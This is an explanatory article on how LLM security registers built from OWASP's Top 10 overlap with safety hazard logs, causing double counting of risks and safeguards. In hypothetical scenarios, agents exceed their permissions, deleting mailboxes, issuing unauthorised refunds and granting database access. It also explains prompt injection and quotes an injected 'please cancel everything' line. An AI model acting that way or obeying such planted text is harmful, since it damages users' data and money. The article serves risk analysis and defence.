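# Safety Risks in LLM Security Lists and Double Counting in Hazard Logs

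## What a hazard log records and what a threat list records

A hazard log records the ways a system could hurt people and what the safety team has done about each of them. The security team keeps a security risk register, which records who might attack the system, which weaknesses they could use, what damage could follow and which controls are in place. Both kinds of record are older than large language models (LLMs). A company that builds a product on an LLM may keep both, and it can start the security register from a published list, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

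Some items on the OWASP list need no attacker. For example, a model can confidently state something false and a user can act on it, or a company can let an LLM-driven program delete files when its job only requires reading them. A safety team that studies the same product will find both problems and log them as hazards. Each defect then has two entries, in separate records with different owners, and anyone who adds up the risk across both records counts it twice. Merging entries carelessly can cause the opposite error, omitting a risk, because two entries with nearly the same title can describe different risks. Most of the terms for distinguishing these cases come from older industries.

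### Hazards, accidents and the hazard log

Some definitions of harm are broader than others. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, has a definition that covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, as given in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines harm as an adverse impact on people only. If an agent (an LLM program that takes actions as well as writing text) wipes a company's design files, it has arguably done harm under the IEC definition, but not under the ministry's unless somebody gets hurt as a result.

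A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whatever its cause. *An Introduction to System Safety Management in the MOD* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2018) gives examples that include a cloud of toxic gas, an exposed high-voltage cable and the loss of radar coverage for air traffic control. The gas and the cable are dangerous in themselves, while the loss of radar coverage is dangerous because air traffic control depends on it. Safety engineers call this second kind of problem functional safety. Software safety is functional because software cannot burn or electrocute anyone directly, but it can hurt people by controlling equipment badly or giving them wrong information that they depend on.

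Functional hazards usually arise when something moves the system from a safe condition into a hazardous one. The ministry's booklet calls this the initiating event, and the accident sequence runs from there through the hazardous state to the accident. Suppose an assistant answers nurses' questions about medicine doses. A nurse types an unusual unit, the model misreads it, and the screen shows ten times the correct dose. The misreading is the initiating event, the hazardous state is a wrong dose on a screen that looks authoritative, the accident is the injection, and the harm is whatever the overdose does to the patient. The sequence can stop at any point, for instance if the nurse notices the error. Safety teams then record an incident, which is an event that could have become an accident but did not.

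It helps to distinguish two kinds of cause, a standing defect and an initiator. The assistant's standing defect is that it displays doses without checking them against a reference table. The initiator is what sets off the sequence of events on a particular day, and it may be a fault, an ordinary user's action or an attacker. A safeguard is any measure, such as a maximum-dose limit in the infusion pump, that reduces the risk either by keeping the system out of the hazardous state or by stopping that state from leading to an accident.

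Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so it applies to accidents, not hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people often mistakenly rate the hazard itself. This can lead to double counting because one hazard can lead to several accidents, and several hazards can lead to the same accident. If three hazards can lead to the same overdose, for example, adding up a risk score for each hazard may count that overdose three times.

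The ministry defines the hazard log as the "continually updated record" of a system's hazards, its possible accidents and the sequences that lead to them, together with information on how the team manages the risk of each hazard and accident. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) adds that the log covers events that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have. A typical hazard entry has a reference number, a description of the hazardous state, the severity of the related accident, a predicted probability and an account of what the team did to reduce the risk, or why it did nothing. Links from each hazard to its accidents and controls belong there too, and they can run many to many. (The rules for opening, closing and owning entries come up later, with practice in defence, rail and medical devices.)

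### Threats, vulnerabilities and catalogues

A threat is a person or event that could damage a system by exploiting a vulnerability, which is a weakness the system actually has. Clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511, the process-plant standard derived from IEC 61508, gives a fair idea of what a security risk register holds. It requires a security risk assessment of a plant's safety systems. The assessment must describe the devices, the threats, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and the measures that reduce or remove the threats.

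A threat catalogue is a published list of attacks or weaknesses that is not written for any particular system. It does not give likelihoods for a team's own product, so a team that copies an entry into its register has to supply them. Four such catalogues come up often in work on LLMs.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which it last updated in August 2026. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, hosts ATLAS, which it describes as a living knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques against AI systems. It also hosts the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community list of types of software and hardware weakness, such as the one that lets attackers insert commands into a database query. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management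 Framework, a companion profile for generative AI and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

OWASP (2026) has expanded the mappings between its list and the other three. A table that links the entries of one catalogue to those of another is called a crosswalk. Crosswalks matter because one attack can have a different name in each catalogue.

A safety analyst starts from a harm or a hazardous state and looks for anything that could cause it, malicious or not, while a security analyst starts from an attacker and asks what they want and which weaknesses would help them get it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) takes the attacker as its starting point. The descriptions of all sixteen tactics, the broad goals that group its techniques, open with the words "The adversary is". CWE is more neutral. MITRE's *About CWE* describes a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances,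 contribute to a vulnerability, and a safety analyst could use that description for a defect almost unchanged.

The OWASP list mixes hazards and threats. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten entries of the 2026 edition in order. Prompt injection, in first place, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, so it requires an attacker by definition. Excessive agency, in third place, means giving an LLM system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Misinformation, in seventh, means false or misleading output that looks credible, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Excessive agency and misinformation are safety-like entries, meaning items in a security catalogue that can cause harm with no attacker present.

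There is a serious reason to keep separate teams and records for safety and security, even though combining them might be simpler. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, points out that engineers may estimate a risk carefully and still land far too low, because a motivated adversary raises the real level. The usual method of splitting a system into parts and analysing each one also works less well, since an attacker can exploit behaviour that emerges only when the parts run together. Johnson proposes that the two disciplines stay separate and exchange information at agreed points. If that is right, overlapping entries are a normal result of doing the work properly, and somebody has to notice them during the exchange.

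The imaginary dose assistant shows what such an overlap looks like on paper.

| Field | Hazard log | Security risk register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Assistant displays a wrong dose | Attacker plants a false dose in a document that the assistant reads |
| Defect | No check against a reference table | No check against a reference table |
| Initiator | Model misreads an unusual unit | Attacker edits the document |
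| Harm | Overdose | Overdose |
| Safeguard | Dose limit in the infusion pump | Dose limit in the infusion pump |

### Attackers in the safety standard

Hazard logs and threat lists have never been cleanly separated. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which long predates LLM products, already includes attackers in hazard analysis. Clause 7.4.2.3 requires analysts to determine the hazards of the equipment and its control system in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that such action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, they should carry out a security threats analysis. Clause 7.5.2.2 adds that once they have identified threats, they should carry out a vulnerability analysis.

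The standard requires the hazard step ("shall") but only recommends the two security steps ("should"). It also does not require any specific action to secure the system, a gap that *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* criticises at some length. A team that follows all three steps records malicious tampering as a cause in its hazard analysis, then records it again as a threat in a second analysis. The overlap is therefore partly a product of the procedure and can occur without anyone making a mistake.

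A technician's mistake can also end up in the security record. Under IEC 61511, the threats that a security assessment must describe include both intentional attacks and unintended events that result from human error.

Some definitions, however, could exclude deliberate harm. The UK Ministry of Defence defines an accident as an event or sequence of events that causes "unintended harm", but it is unclear whose intent counts. Read strictly, the word "unintended" would leave a deliberate poisoning out of the hazard log, even though the hazardous state on the screen is the same. Two competent teams could interpret the word differently, and one would then have an entry that the other lacks.

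An intrusion can affect hazards in three ways, which *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* illustrates with a chemical reactor. An intruder can cause a hazard, for example by letting in too much reactant so that the temperature rises. An intruder can also make a known hazard more frequent. Engineers who expected the reactor to overheat once a year may see it overheat every day, which invalidates the safety analysis they based on experience. Finally, an intruder can disable a safeguard, for example by blocking the sensor signals that should trigger a shutdown. In all three cases, the security event comes earlier in an accident sequence that the safety team may already have recorded.

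### Four relations between similar records

Two records that look alike can stand in any of four relations.

1. They are the same record twice. The security register has "misinformation: invented drug interactions", and the hazard log has "assistant reports drug interactions that do not exist".
2. They have one shared cause and different initiators. An email agent with needless power to delete a whole mailbox does so after misreading its owner's request, or after following an instruction that a stranger hid in a message.
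3. One is the cause of the other. The register notes that outsiders can edit the web pages that a first-aid chatbot searches, and the log notes that the chatbot may give dangerous advice.
4. They use the same word for different things. "Misinformation" means the model's own errors in one record, and in the other it means propaganda that users produce with the model on purpose.

If two entries have the same defect, initiator and harm, one of them is a duplicate, whatever their titles. If only the initiators differ, as in the dose table, the entries share a cause and both describe something real. This second pattern is common well outside software. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, a French engineering reference, notes that several accident scenarios can generally lead to the same hazardous event.

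Suppose, with invented figures, that the safety team expects false drug interactions to injure a patient about once in fifty years, or 0.02 times a year. If the security team has copied that risk under another title, adding the two records gives 0.04, twice the true figure. Closing one record and pointing it to the other corrects this double counting.

Treating two entries as duplicates because they share a cause understates the risk. Suppose mistakes by the email agent destroy a mailbox 0.02 times a year and attacks do so 0.01 times. These are separate events that come from one defect, the agent's unnecessary power to delete, so the total is 0.03. Keeping only the larger figure would give 0.02, which is a third too low. Removing that power lowers both figures, so the records should link to the same defect but keep their own frequencies. The figure for attacks is less reliable, for the reason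 Johnson gives.

When a threat in the security register causes a hazard in the log, whether to add their figures depends on what the hazard's figure already includes. If the safety team put dangerous first-aid advice at 0.03 a year, and 0.01 of that comes from edited web pages, then adding the register's 0.01 for the same tampering counts it twice. Both entries should stay open because different people will fix them, but the total should include the harm only once.

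Merging two different risks because they share a name deletes one of them. Aviation safety has also had trouble with a word that has two meanings. In *ARMS Terminology for ECAST*, a set of slides on aviation safety terms, Nisula (2008) found two conflicting definitions of "mitigation". The classic definition covered only measures that reduce the consequences after an accident, whereas the International Civil Aviation Organization used the word for every kind of risk control. Nisula advised avoiding the word.

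Safeguards can be double counted, just as risks can. Both rows of the dose table rely on the limit in the infusion pump. An assessor who sees a safeguard in each record may conclude that two independent barriers stand between the assistant and the patient, and reduce the estimated risk for each. This mistake, called double credit, makes the system look safer than it is, because there is only one pump, and if its limit fails, it fails for both the honest error and the attack.

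## Overreliance, misinformation and excessive agency in the OWASP lists, 2023 to 2026

OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023. A 2025 edition followed, and then the current one, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August. Excessive agency has kept its name in all three. In 2025, misinformation replaced an entry on overreliance, which means trusting model output without checking it. The two names describe different points in the same accident, so teams that started from different editions can record the same harm in entries that look unrelated.

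### From overreliance to misinformation

According to an unofficial online copy of the 2023 entry, *LLM09*, overreliance occurs when "systems or people depend on LLMs" to make decisions or produce content without enough oversight. The model contributes by producing wrong, inappropriate or unsafe material. OWASP listed misinformation only as one of the results, alongside miscommunication, legal trouble and lost reputation. It also warned that code written by a model could contain unnoticed security flaws. It recommended rigorous review, continuous validation and disclaimers.

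OWASP reversed this in the 2025 edition, where *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* treats the false output as the vulnerability and overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the effects worse. The main cause it names is hallucination, in which the model fills gaps in its training data with statistical patterns and produces fabricated content that seems accurate. It also names biases from the training data and incomplete information. All of these can occur without anyone intending harm. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a security company's guide to the 2025 list, treats Misinformation as the old Overreliance entry under a new name.

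The 2026 definition is wider again. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The entry now lists ambiguous prompts as a cause, alongside hallucination and biased data. Including workflows and agents revives an idea from 2023, when OWASP wrote of systems as well as people depending on a model. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review, reads the 2025 entry as mostly about users who trust fluent text too readily, and considers that too narrow now that models write production code, authorise actions and coordinate other agents.

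*Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, by the training company SecureFlag, also describes the core risk as someone or something trusting wrong output and acting on it. This is overreliance, which was the title of an entry in 2023, became a side issue in 2025, and is now central again.

In the dose assistant example described earlier, the 2023 entry fits the nurse who injects the displayed dose without checking it, which is a missing safeguard. The 2025 entry fits the wrong dose on the screen, which is the hazardous state. The 2026 entry fits the wrong dose together with whoever or whatever acts on it, including an infusion pump that takes its setting straight from the model. A team that copied each edition's entry into its hazard log as it came out could have three open records for the same overdose. If it rated each at 0.02 injuries a year (an invented figure), the log would total 0.06,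 three times the estimated rate.

Attackers can still cause misinformation. SecureFlag notes that they can write ordinary-looking claims designed to make a model assert something false. If they use prompt injection or poison the data a model learns from, those methods have their own entries, and the misinformation entry covers the resulting failure. A single planted falsehood can therefore produce two records even within the security register, one for the cause and one for the effect. As with the edited web pages and the first-aid chatbot, the harm should count once.

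### Two chatbots and no attacker

OWASP's leading example of misinformation in 2025 is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave travellers false information, causing operational disruption and a lawsuit that the airline lost. SecureFlag describes a similar case, in which an airline's customer service bot gave the wrong refund policy. Nobody tricked the bot, and the customer had asked an ordinary question. The customer believed the answer, lost money and sued, and the company ended up liable.

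This is clearly a misinformation case, but it would still be missing from most hazard logs. A passenger's financial loss does not fit easily under the IEC's definition of harm or the UK Ministry of Defence's narrower one. The security team would record the chatbot's error because OWASP lists legal liability and reputational damage among the consequences of misinformation, while the safety team, correctly applying its own definition, would have nothing to log. A security entry that resembles a safety risk therefore does not always have a counterpart in the hazard log, and an analyst who looks for one may force a match.

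The other example does have a partner. OWASP imagines a company that offers a medical diagnosis chatbot without making sure that it is accurate enough. The chatbot gives poor information, patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP lists this under "Example Attack Scenarios" but notes that the breakdown "did not require a malicious attacker" and arose from insufficient oversight and an unreliable system. It also calls this a breakdown of "safety and security", which is the closest OWASP comes in the list to conceding that a safety team would want the same record.

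The two teams would probably fill in the harm column differently, however. OWASP's last sentence on the scenario is about the company, which risks reputational and financial damage even without an active attacker, while a hazard log would record the injured patient. Under a literal reading of the duplicate test, the two records would not match, because one mentions a patient and the other a court case. But the lawsuit follows from the injury, so it is better to treat it as a later step in the same accident. The injury then counts once in the safety figures, and the cost of the suit can go into the financial figures.

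The remaining 2025 examples vary in how much they resemble hazards. ChatGPT invented legal cases that caused trouble in court, which was embarrassing and expensive but injured nobody. Chatbots have also suggested uncertainty about health questions where there is none, leading users to believe that unsupported treatments were still under debate. This could hurt someone, and it is harder to catch than a wrong dose because no single statement has to be outright false. OWASP's last example is code assistants that recommend insecure or nonexistent software libraries. An attacker can then publish something harmful under the invented name, a case with complications covered later.

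### Excessive agency

The definition of excessive agency has changed much less. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 version describes a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from the model. Only manipulated outputs imply an attacker, but all three kinds can lead to the same damage.

Since 2023, OWASP has said that excessive agency typically has one or more of three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The terms are easy to confuse, but each cause has a separate fix.

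Excessive functionality means an agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its task does not need. *LLM08*, a copy of the 2023 entry, gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository. The developer picks a ready-made plugin that can also modify them. Replacing it with a plugin that can only read would remove the unneeded function.

Excessive permissions concern a tool's access to other systems. If the replacement plugin has only a read function but logs in to the repository with an administrator's account, anyone who finds a way to send other commands through that login can still delete files. A read-only account fixes this.

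Excessive autonomy concerns whether someone must approve an agent's actions before it takes them. If an agent's job includes deleting documents, its delete function and its permission to delete are both justified. But it still has too much autonomy if it can delete a whole folder without asking, and a confirmation step would reduce that autonomy.

The damage can be triggered in several ways. The 2023 text includes prompt injection and a malicious plugin, but also badly written prompts with no ill intent and a model that simply performs poorly. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* adds hostile sources found in newer systems, such as a compromised extension that the agent called earlier or a compromised agent working alongside it. The underlying defect is unchanged, so this is one shared cause with several initiators, as in the earlier mailbox example. The 2025 entry has its own mailbox example,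 in which a personal assistant is given access to someone's email to summarise incoming messages, a task that requires only read access. OWASP presents this as an attack, but an assistant that can do more than read could also misuse the mailbox through an honest error.

OWASP does not say how severe the damage would be. The impact depends on which systems the application can reach, so two products with the same entry in their registers can have very different risks. A register that copies the entry's text without adding the product's own tools, accounts and confirmation steps gives the safety team almost no information about the product's risk.

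OWASP also distinguishes excessive agency from insecure output handling, which is insufficient scrutiny of what the model produces. Either defect can occur without the other. For example, an assistant with only the powers its task requires can still do damage if no software checks its output before passing it on. A single accident can involve both defects, but they need separate fixes, so each should have its own record, linked to that accident.

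OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025, with codes ASI01 to ASI10. Its risks include goal hijacking and rogue agents, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition of the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts as an agent, with tools to call, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. The LLM list's entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption both refer to the agentic list.

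The boundary makes sense in principle but is hard to apply, because a product can cross it by adding a tool. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, another vendor's guide, says that many real incidents fall on the boundary and that OWASP advises reading both lists. Reading both is sensible, but copying both into one register without linking the entries can add a third record for an accident already recorded in the hazard log and under excessive agency.

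### Which of the ten entries need an attacker

According to Real Python, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but renamed one and widened the scope of several. The table below shows whether each category can cause harm with no attacker present. Harm is meant in OWASP's broad sense, which includes lost money, exposed data and interrupted service as well as injury. These assessments are based on each category's definition and examples, using the 2025 text where it contains the basic definition.

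| 2026 entry | Harm with no attacker? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prompt injection | Yes, as OWASP defines it | Infosecurity Magazine reports that the input may come from a legitimate user as well as a malicious one |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Users enter private data by accident and the model later exposes it to others |
| 3. Excessive agency | Yes | Unexpected or ambiguous outputs can trigger the damage |
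| 4. Supply chain | Not ruled out | OWASP writes of weaknesses that affect the integrity of data and models, without specifying an attacker |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | No | Someone manipulates data in order to introduce flaws, backdoors or biases |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Partly | Heavy use can exhaust a service or a budget, but stealing the model takes a thief |
| 7. Misinformation | Yes | OWASP's medical chatbot harms patients without an attacker |
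| 8. Hidden context exposure | No | In SecureFlag's definition, an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs the hidden text |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Yes | Tenable notes that a vector store can leak data between users inadvertently |
| 10. Improper output handling | Not ruled out | The defect is too little checking of model output, whatever produced that output |

A vector store is a database that holds passages of text as lists of numbers so that a program can find them by meaning. Many applications search one before the model answers and add the results to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Hidden context is everything the application gives the model but does not show the user, such as the developer's instructions, retrieved policy text and descriptions of the available tools.

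OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, although the term usually implies an attacker. If a customer pastes in an old email containing the words "please cancel everything" and the assistant cancels everything, the incident would fall within the definition. Most security teams would call it a bug and a safety team would log it as an unintended cancellation, but OWASP's wording puts it in the same category as a deliberate hijack. Anyone comparing records needs to know which meaning the register's author used.

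The data poisoning entry is about deliberate manipulation. Accidentally biased training data can distort a model's answers in the same way, but it appears among the causes of misinformation. The two entries can therefore describe the same bad answer and differ only in whether someone intended it. Investigators may be unable to tell. Until they can, it seems safer to keep one record for the bad answer, listing both possible causes, than to open a record for each.

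Unbounded consumption is the hardest row because its emphasis shifted between editions while its title stayed the same. *LLM10* (Romero, 2026), a blog post for the security company FireTail, describes the 2025 entry as users submitting too many prompts, or prompts that are too long or complex. This depletes resources and can lead to denial of service, where nobody can use the system. An impatient user can cause this without intending any harm.

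Invicti reports that OWASP reframed the 2026 entry around cost asymmetry. An attacker spends almost nothing to trigger computation that is expensive for the victim, for example by sending a crafted request to a model that reasons at length before answering. Infosecurity Magazine summarizes the definition as attackers disrupting the service, running up unsustainable costs or copying the model. The underlying weakness is that the application allows excessive and uncontrolled use, so disruption and unsustainable costs can also occur without an attacker, while copying the model requires intent.

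Suppose an agent fails to save a file and retries all night, calling the model each time. By morning it has spent the month's budget and the service has stopped. OWASP's suggested controls, which include spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents, would stop both this agent and an attacker's flood of requests. If the service is the dose assistant and it stops at the start of a busy shift, the safety team would record a functional hazard of the same type as losing radar coverage, and the security team would record the same interruption as a loss of availability.

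Eight of the ten entries, then, can cause some kind of harm without an attacker, or at least do not exclude it. That count overstates the overlap with the hazard log, because exposed data and a wasted budget are losses that in many products never lead to injury or property damage. The table shows where an accidental cause is possible. Whether the safety team will have logged it depends on the product and on the team's definition of harm.

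### Codes that changed meaning

People often use OWASP's short codes as shorthand for risks, which is unsafe because OWASP assigns the codes by rank and the ranks change. LLM09 meant Overreliance in 2023, Misinformation in 2025 and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2026. LLM08 meant Excessive Agency in 2023, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2025 and Hidden Context Exposure in 2026. Excessive Agency moved from LLM08 in 2023 to LLM06 in 2025 and LLM03 in 2026. Only LLM01 (prompt injection) and LLM02 (sensitive information disclosure) kept their meaning from 2025 to 2026.

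The 2025 and 2026 codes include the year, as in LLM09:2025, which removes the ambiguity, but many people leave it out. Romero's post *LLM10: Unbounded Consumption* used the correct code when FireTail published it in January 2026. Seven months later, LLM10 was Improper Output Handling. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities* (2026), a security vendor's guide, notes that OWASP's main web page still listed the 2025 entries after the new edition had come out. Someone who looked up "LLM07" there would find System Prompt Leakage instead of the 2026 entry, Misinformation.

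Errors can follow in both directions when a team matches records by code. Suppose a hospital has kept a register for the dose assistant since 2023:

- An entry from 2023, coded LLM09, records that nurses accept displayed doses without checking.
- An entry from 2025, also coded LLM09, records that the assistant invents doses.
- An entry from 2026, again coded LLM09, records that the vector store lets one ward see another ward's patient notes.
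- A second entry from 2026, coded LLM07, records that the assistant states wrong doses which the pump then accepts.

A script that merges entries with the same code would combine the first three. The leak between wards would then be hidden in a record about doses, and whoever closed the dose problem would close the leak too. The script would leave the LLM07 entry separate, although it concerns the same wrong dose as two of the others. The register would lose one risk and count another twice, in both cases because the script treats a ranking as an identifier.

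Names are more stable than codes, but they change too. In 2026, System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, and its scope grew to cover tool descriptions and retrieved text as well as the developer's instructions. A 2025 record titled "system prompt leakage" is therefore narrower than a 2026 record under the new heading, and closing the older one as a duplicate is fine only if the newer one mentions the prompt. Real Python reports that OWASP dropped model theft after 2023, but unbounded consumption now includes one form of it, copying a model through large numbers of queries. A team with an old entry on model theft would have no reason to search under that heading.

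OWASP has dealt with a version of this problem in its own document. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces the links in each entry with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine outside frameworks, citing a fixed version of each. A company's register could likewise store the year with every code. It could also include a sentence describing the product's actual defect, which would make it possible to match the record to later editions.

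### A quality problem or a security problem

One reasonable objection to putting misinformation on a security list is that security concerns adversaries, and a model that makes things up has none. MITRE's ATLAS, whose tactics all begin with an adversary, reflects this narrower view. On this argument, a hallucinating model is a defective product, like a calculator that sometimes adds wrongly. The people who test and improve the product should deal with it, and putting it on the security team's list gives the problem to people who cannot fix it.

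OWASP's own remedies partly support the objection. The 2025 entry recommends eight measures, including connecting the model to verified sources, training it further, having people check facts, labelling more clearly and educating users better. Only one of the eight, secure coding practices, is traditionally a security team's job. The others would fit in a quality plan. Practitioners may have reasoned similarly when they ranked misinformation near the bottom of OWASP's 2026 vote, though Invicti attributes the low ranking to teams judging the risk by older uses of LLMs.

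OWASP has answered this objection in two ways. The 2025 answer points to consequences. Misinformation can lead to security breaches, reputational damage and legal liability, and the medical chatbot case shows that a company can suffer harm without an attacker. This establishes that the problem is serious, but a problem can be serious and expensive without belonging on a security list, so the objection mostly stands.

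The 2026 answer is stronger. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP writes that when a model's output drives a decision or a call to another program, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that files a critical report about a nonexistent flaw in some code, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. This is a weak illustration, since wasted time is clearly a quality complaint. SecureFlag gives better examples, in which an agent acts on wrong information about the current state of a resource and issues an unauthorised refund, wrongly grants a permission or skips a safety check.

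If an agent gives a stranger access to a patient database because it incorrectly treats the request as approved by a manager, access control has failed. Any useful definition of security would include this failure, even if the stranger neither lied nor noticed the error. Once a model can change permissions, its factual errors are security errors, and the separation that the objection relies on no longer holds.

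The argument does not cover every case. Air Canada's chatbot took no action in any system. It made a statement and a person relied on it, so OWASP's 2026 reasoning does not cover its own best-known example of misinformation. For a chatbot that only displays text, the objection still applies, and a company could reasonably leave such errors to its quality team or, where people could get hurt, to its safety team. For an agent with access to other systems, the security team has to be involved. Classification matters less than it seems to, as long as somebody owns the record and everyone else's record refers to it. The worst outcome is that each team assumes another is responsible for the problem.

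The 2026 answer can also lead anyone who adds up risks to count the same event more than once. A wrong answer can become a wrong action only if the application has the power to act, and that power may be excessive agency. Suppose a refund agent invents a policy and pays out on it. The invented policy is misinformation, paying without checking the customer's records is improper output handling, and the authority to pay any amount without approval is excessive agency. These three defects need separate fixes, but together they produced one payment. If the company expects twelve such payments a year (again an invented figure) and enters twelve against each defect, its register shows 36 payments instead of twelve.

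Safeguards have the same problem. When OWASP announced the new edition, Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 project, said that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and place enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. Failing is the safety team's concern and being fooled is the security team's, but Wilson proposes the same controls for both. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Overreliance* similarly recommends against letting model responses automatically trigger emails, payments or changes to security settings without checks, and describes the benefit as a reduced impact from "wrong or manipulated outputs".

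Using one approval step for both accidents and attacks is good design. But the records may list that step as a control for misinformation, excessive agency and prompt injection, and once more in the hazard log. An assessor could then count four barriers where the company has one.

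## OWASP's 2026 incident count and what it counted

Before 2026, OWASP ranked its ten entries by practitioners' judgement. For the new edition it also gathered 7,714 records of incidents involving LLMs and checked practitioners' votes against them. This could help a safety team, which wants to know how often something goes wrong as well as how much it worries people. But a count of records can contain the same double counting as a hazard log, so its usefulness depends on what each record represents.

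### The vote and the record

The records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company that quotes Steve Wilson on the method. The project built classifiers, programs that sort each record into a category. They sorted 6,639 records and left out 1,075, about 14% of the total, that had too little detail. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

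The vote still carries three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders chose this split because they think one noisy year of data should not override practitioners' collective judgement. A quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, although it ranked near the top by incidents, and it finished seventh, up from ninth in 2025. Prompt injection stayed first because practitioners voted it first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

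OWASP probably combined the practitioner vote and the incident record using something finer than ranks, such as each entry's share of the vote, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a poor showing in the data. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives the formula, but a weighted average of ranks doesn't seem to fit the results. It could explain misinformation's seventh place: if misinformation came ninth in the vote and second in the record (both ranks are guesses), it would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25. But prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the record, would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree, so if it came second in both, it would score 2 and take first place instead.

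### Two gaps and two explanations

OWASP sees the misinformation gap as a warning that practitioners underestimate how often wrong answers lead to wrong actions. Advait Patel, an engineer who created one of OWASP's tools, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what people worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm.

The public count understates the risk of prompt injection because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop this attack, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", according to the OWASP report as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

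This reasoning is familiar in safety engineering. A boiler with a good relief valve may run for decades without exploding, but explosion stays in its hazard log. Many risk registers therefore rate each risk twice, once before any safeguards and once after them. Incident counts measure the risk after safeguards. Practitioners who vote may well have the risk before safeguards in mind, so the two halves of OWASP's ranking may be measuring different quantities.

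The explanation is plausible, but a low count cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if attackers seldom succeeded for other reasons, or if the classifiers filed the attacks under another heading. Patel takes the low count as a sign that defences work, while Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models learn to detect them. Both can be right if the defences that work are outside the model, such as tight permissions that keep a fooled agent from reaching anything valuable.

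OWASP also discounts the low incident count for prompt injection but accepts the high count for misinformation. Both choices may be correct, but showing that requires evidence from outside the corpus.

A team that uses these numbers for its own product can credit the same defence twice. For example, it might take the low incident count to mean that prompt injection is unlikely, then lower its estimate again because it has installed an input filter. If defences helped keep the count low, the count already reflects the effect of such filters.

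### What one record stands for

None of the published accounts of the ranking names the databases. OWASP's announcement mentions only thousands of real-world incidents, while ReversingLabs and Invicti describe only the types of database. The accounts also don't specify whether one record could carry several labels or whether OWASP removed duplicates. All three omissions matter because the established databases count different things.

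Most vulnerability databases build on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a programme that gives an identifier to each publicly known software flaw that can be fixed independently of any other. Five products that include the same faulty library share one identifier, since one repair to the library removes the fault. If five teams each made the same mistake in their own code, the programme assigns five identifiers. When two identifiers turn out to describe one flaw, the programme keeps one and marks the other as rejected, with a note pointing to the one it kept, much like closing a duplicate hazard log entry and pointing it to the master record. When one identifier turns out to cover several flaws that need separate fixes, the programme splits them by issuing new identifiers.

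The AI Incident Database collects cases in which people allege that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It counts each event as one incident and tracks the reports about it, mostly news articles, separately, so fifty articles about one crash count as fifty reports and one incident.

Suppose three hospitals run dose assistants built on the same faulty library. An intruder exploits the fault at each hospital, one patient is overdosed at each, and newspapers publish forty articles. CVE would have one record, and the AI Incident Database would have three incidents with forty reports between them. A corpus that joined the two sources would hold four records, or 41 if it counted reports. The right count depends on its purpose. A developer estimating how much there is to repair needs the one CVE record, and a safety team estimating how often patients are harmed needs the three incidents, but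 neither needs the total of 41.

The figure of four is a problem because it adds a cause to its own consequences. It also mixes actual events with possible ones. A CVE record can describe a flaw that attackers have used many times or one that no attacker has used. OWASP and its commentators call all 7,714 records incidents, but an entry in a vulnerability database shows only that a weakness existed, and a safety team would not call that an incident.

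### How one public dataset merges its records

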